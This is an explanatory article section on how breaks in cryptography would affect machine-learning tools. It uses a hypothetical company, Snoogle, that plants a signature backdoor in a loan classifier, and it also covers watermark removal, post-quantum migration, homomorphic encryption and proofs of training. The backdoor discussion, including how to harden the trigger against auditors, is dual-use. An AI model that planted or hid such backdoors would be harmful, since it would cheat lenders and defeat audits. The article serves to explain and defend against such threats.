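The effect on a signature backdoor would depend on the scheme. Ngo and colleagues used Ed25519, which relies on elliptic curves, and Dilithium2, from which NIST developed ML-DSA. If someone broke the scheme Snoogle had chosen, anyone who read the verification key in the weights could forge a signature. An auditor could use the forgery to demonstrate the backdoor, and a stranger could use it to get a loan without paying Snoogle. Snoogle could avoid both problems in future models by using hash-based signatures. The smallest in NIST's 2024 standard are about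 63,000 bits, which would fit in the low-order bits of an ImageNet photograph but not in those of a CIFAR-10 image.

If someone broke elliptic curves, Snoogle could prove false statements about training and inference in proof systems that rely on them. Proofs that the bank had already checked would remain convincing, provided that nobody had secretly found the attack earlier. But with encryption, an attacker can use a new method to decrypt old recordings. Similarly, if hospitals in federated learning use an elliptic curve to agree on their masks, a server that records the exchange could later calculate the masks and uncover each hospital's update.

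If someone broke a watermark's pseudorandom function, outsiders might be able to detect the mark, remove it or add it to their own text. The provider could protect new text by combining two different functions with separate keys, for instance by outputting 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 elsewhere. The result looks random as long as either function is secure, and the extra computation is tiny compared with running a language model.

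### How the internet replaces weak cryptography

Web browsers use the same idea to protect key agreement. In a hybrid scheme, the browser and server carry out one exchange with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then derive their keys from both shared secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods. This takes more bandwidth. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives 2,272 bytes for an exchange with a common version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes for one with a modern elliptic curve, so the hybrid needs 2,336 bytes.

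Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Patton and Schwabe reported that it protected just over 35 per cent of non-automated web traffic at Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the share had passed half by October 2025, and it has kept rising since. Encryption came before signatures because spies can record traffic today and decrypt it once they have a large enough quantum computer. Replacing signatures has been less urgent because an attacker cannot use a future quantum computer to impersonate a server in a conversation that has already ended.

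The AI discoveries have added pressure to finish migrating to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* lists deadlines for the most important US government systems: the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST reviewed Anthropic's research, reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to migrate their own systems by mid-2027. CIRG also recommends continuing the migration, because breaking the older methods would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

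CIRG advises organisations to choose high security levels, use hybrids and design systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, a property called crypto-agility. Crypto-agility matters because nobody knows which assumption will fail next. It works well on the web, where a browser and a server negotiate their algorithms each time they connect.

### Replacing cryptography in machine learning

Some machine-learning tools can be just as agile. A publisher can re-sign a model with a new algorithm, or attach two signatures from the start. A company that hosts a chatbot can change its watermark overnight, although text already produced will keep the old one.

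Hardware is harder to change. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports the US National Security Agency's warning that the mechanisms devices use to verify their firmware and establish trust can be hard or impossible to replace. Confidential computing relies on such mechanisms, including secret keys built into the chips. If the signature scheme that uses those keys were broken, data centres might have to buy new processors.

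There is no simple way to combine two homomorphic encryption schemes so that data stays secret if one is broken. Suppose a client splits x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, then encrypts x₁ and y₁ with one scheme and x₂ and y₂ with another. The server can add x and y by adding the parts separately. But xy includes x₁y₂, and the server cannot multiply two numbers encrypted under different schemes. If a scheme were broken, the client could use a new one for future queries, but it could not take back ciphertexts that someone had already copied. The harm would depend on how long the data stays sensitive, which may be only a few years for a loan application but is a lifetime for a patient's DNA.

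A proof of training also takes a lot of work to replace. Snoogle would need to have kept the data, the random numbers and a record of the training run, and would have to do all the proving again. If the new proof system uses a different prime, Snoogle would also have to rewrite the equations. It could make two proofs with different systems at the start, but this would roughly double the computation needed for proving, which is already thousands of times that needed for training.

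If someone learned to find collisions in the hash function used to commit to the data, Snoogle might be able to prepare two datasets with the same commitment and choose later which one to reveal. Snoogle could commit to the data again with a stronger hash function, but it would have to prove that both commitments contained the same data while people still trusted the old one.

A released model is hard to update, which is a disadvantage for an attacker who has planted a backdoor in it. Snoogle can protect a signature backdoor in advance by requiring signatures from two different schemes, but it cannot change a classifier that the bank has already downloaded. Like a spy who stores encrypted traffic to decrypt later, the bank can keep the file and test it again whenever someone publishes a better algorithm. By the time a test finds the backdoor, though, Snoogle's customers may have spent the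 money.
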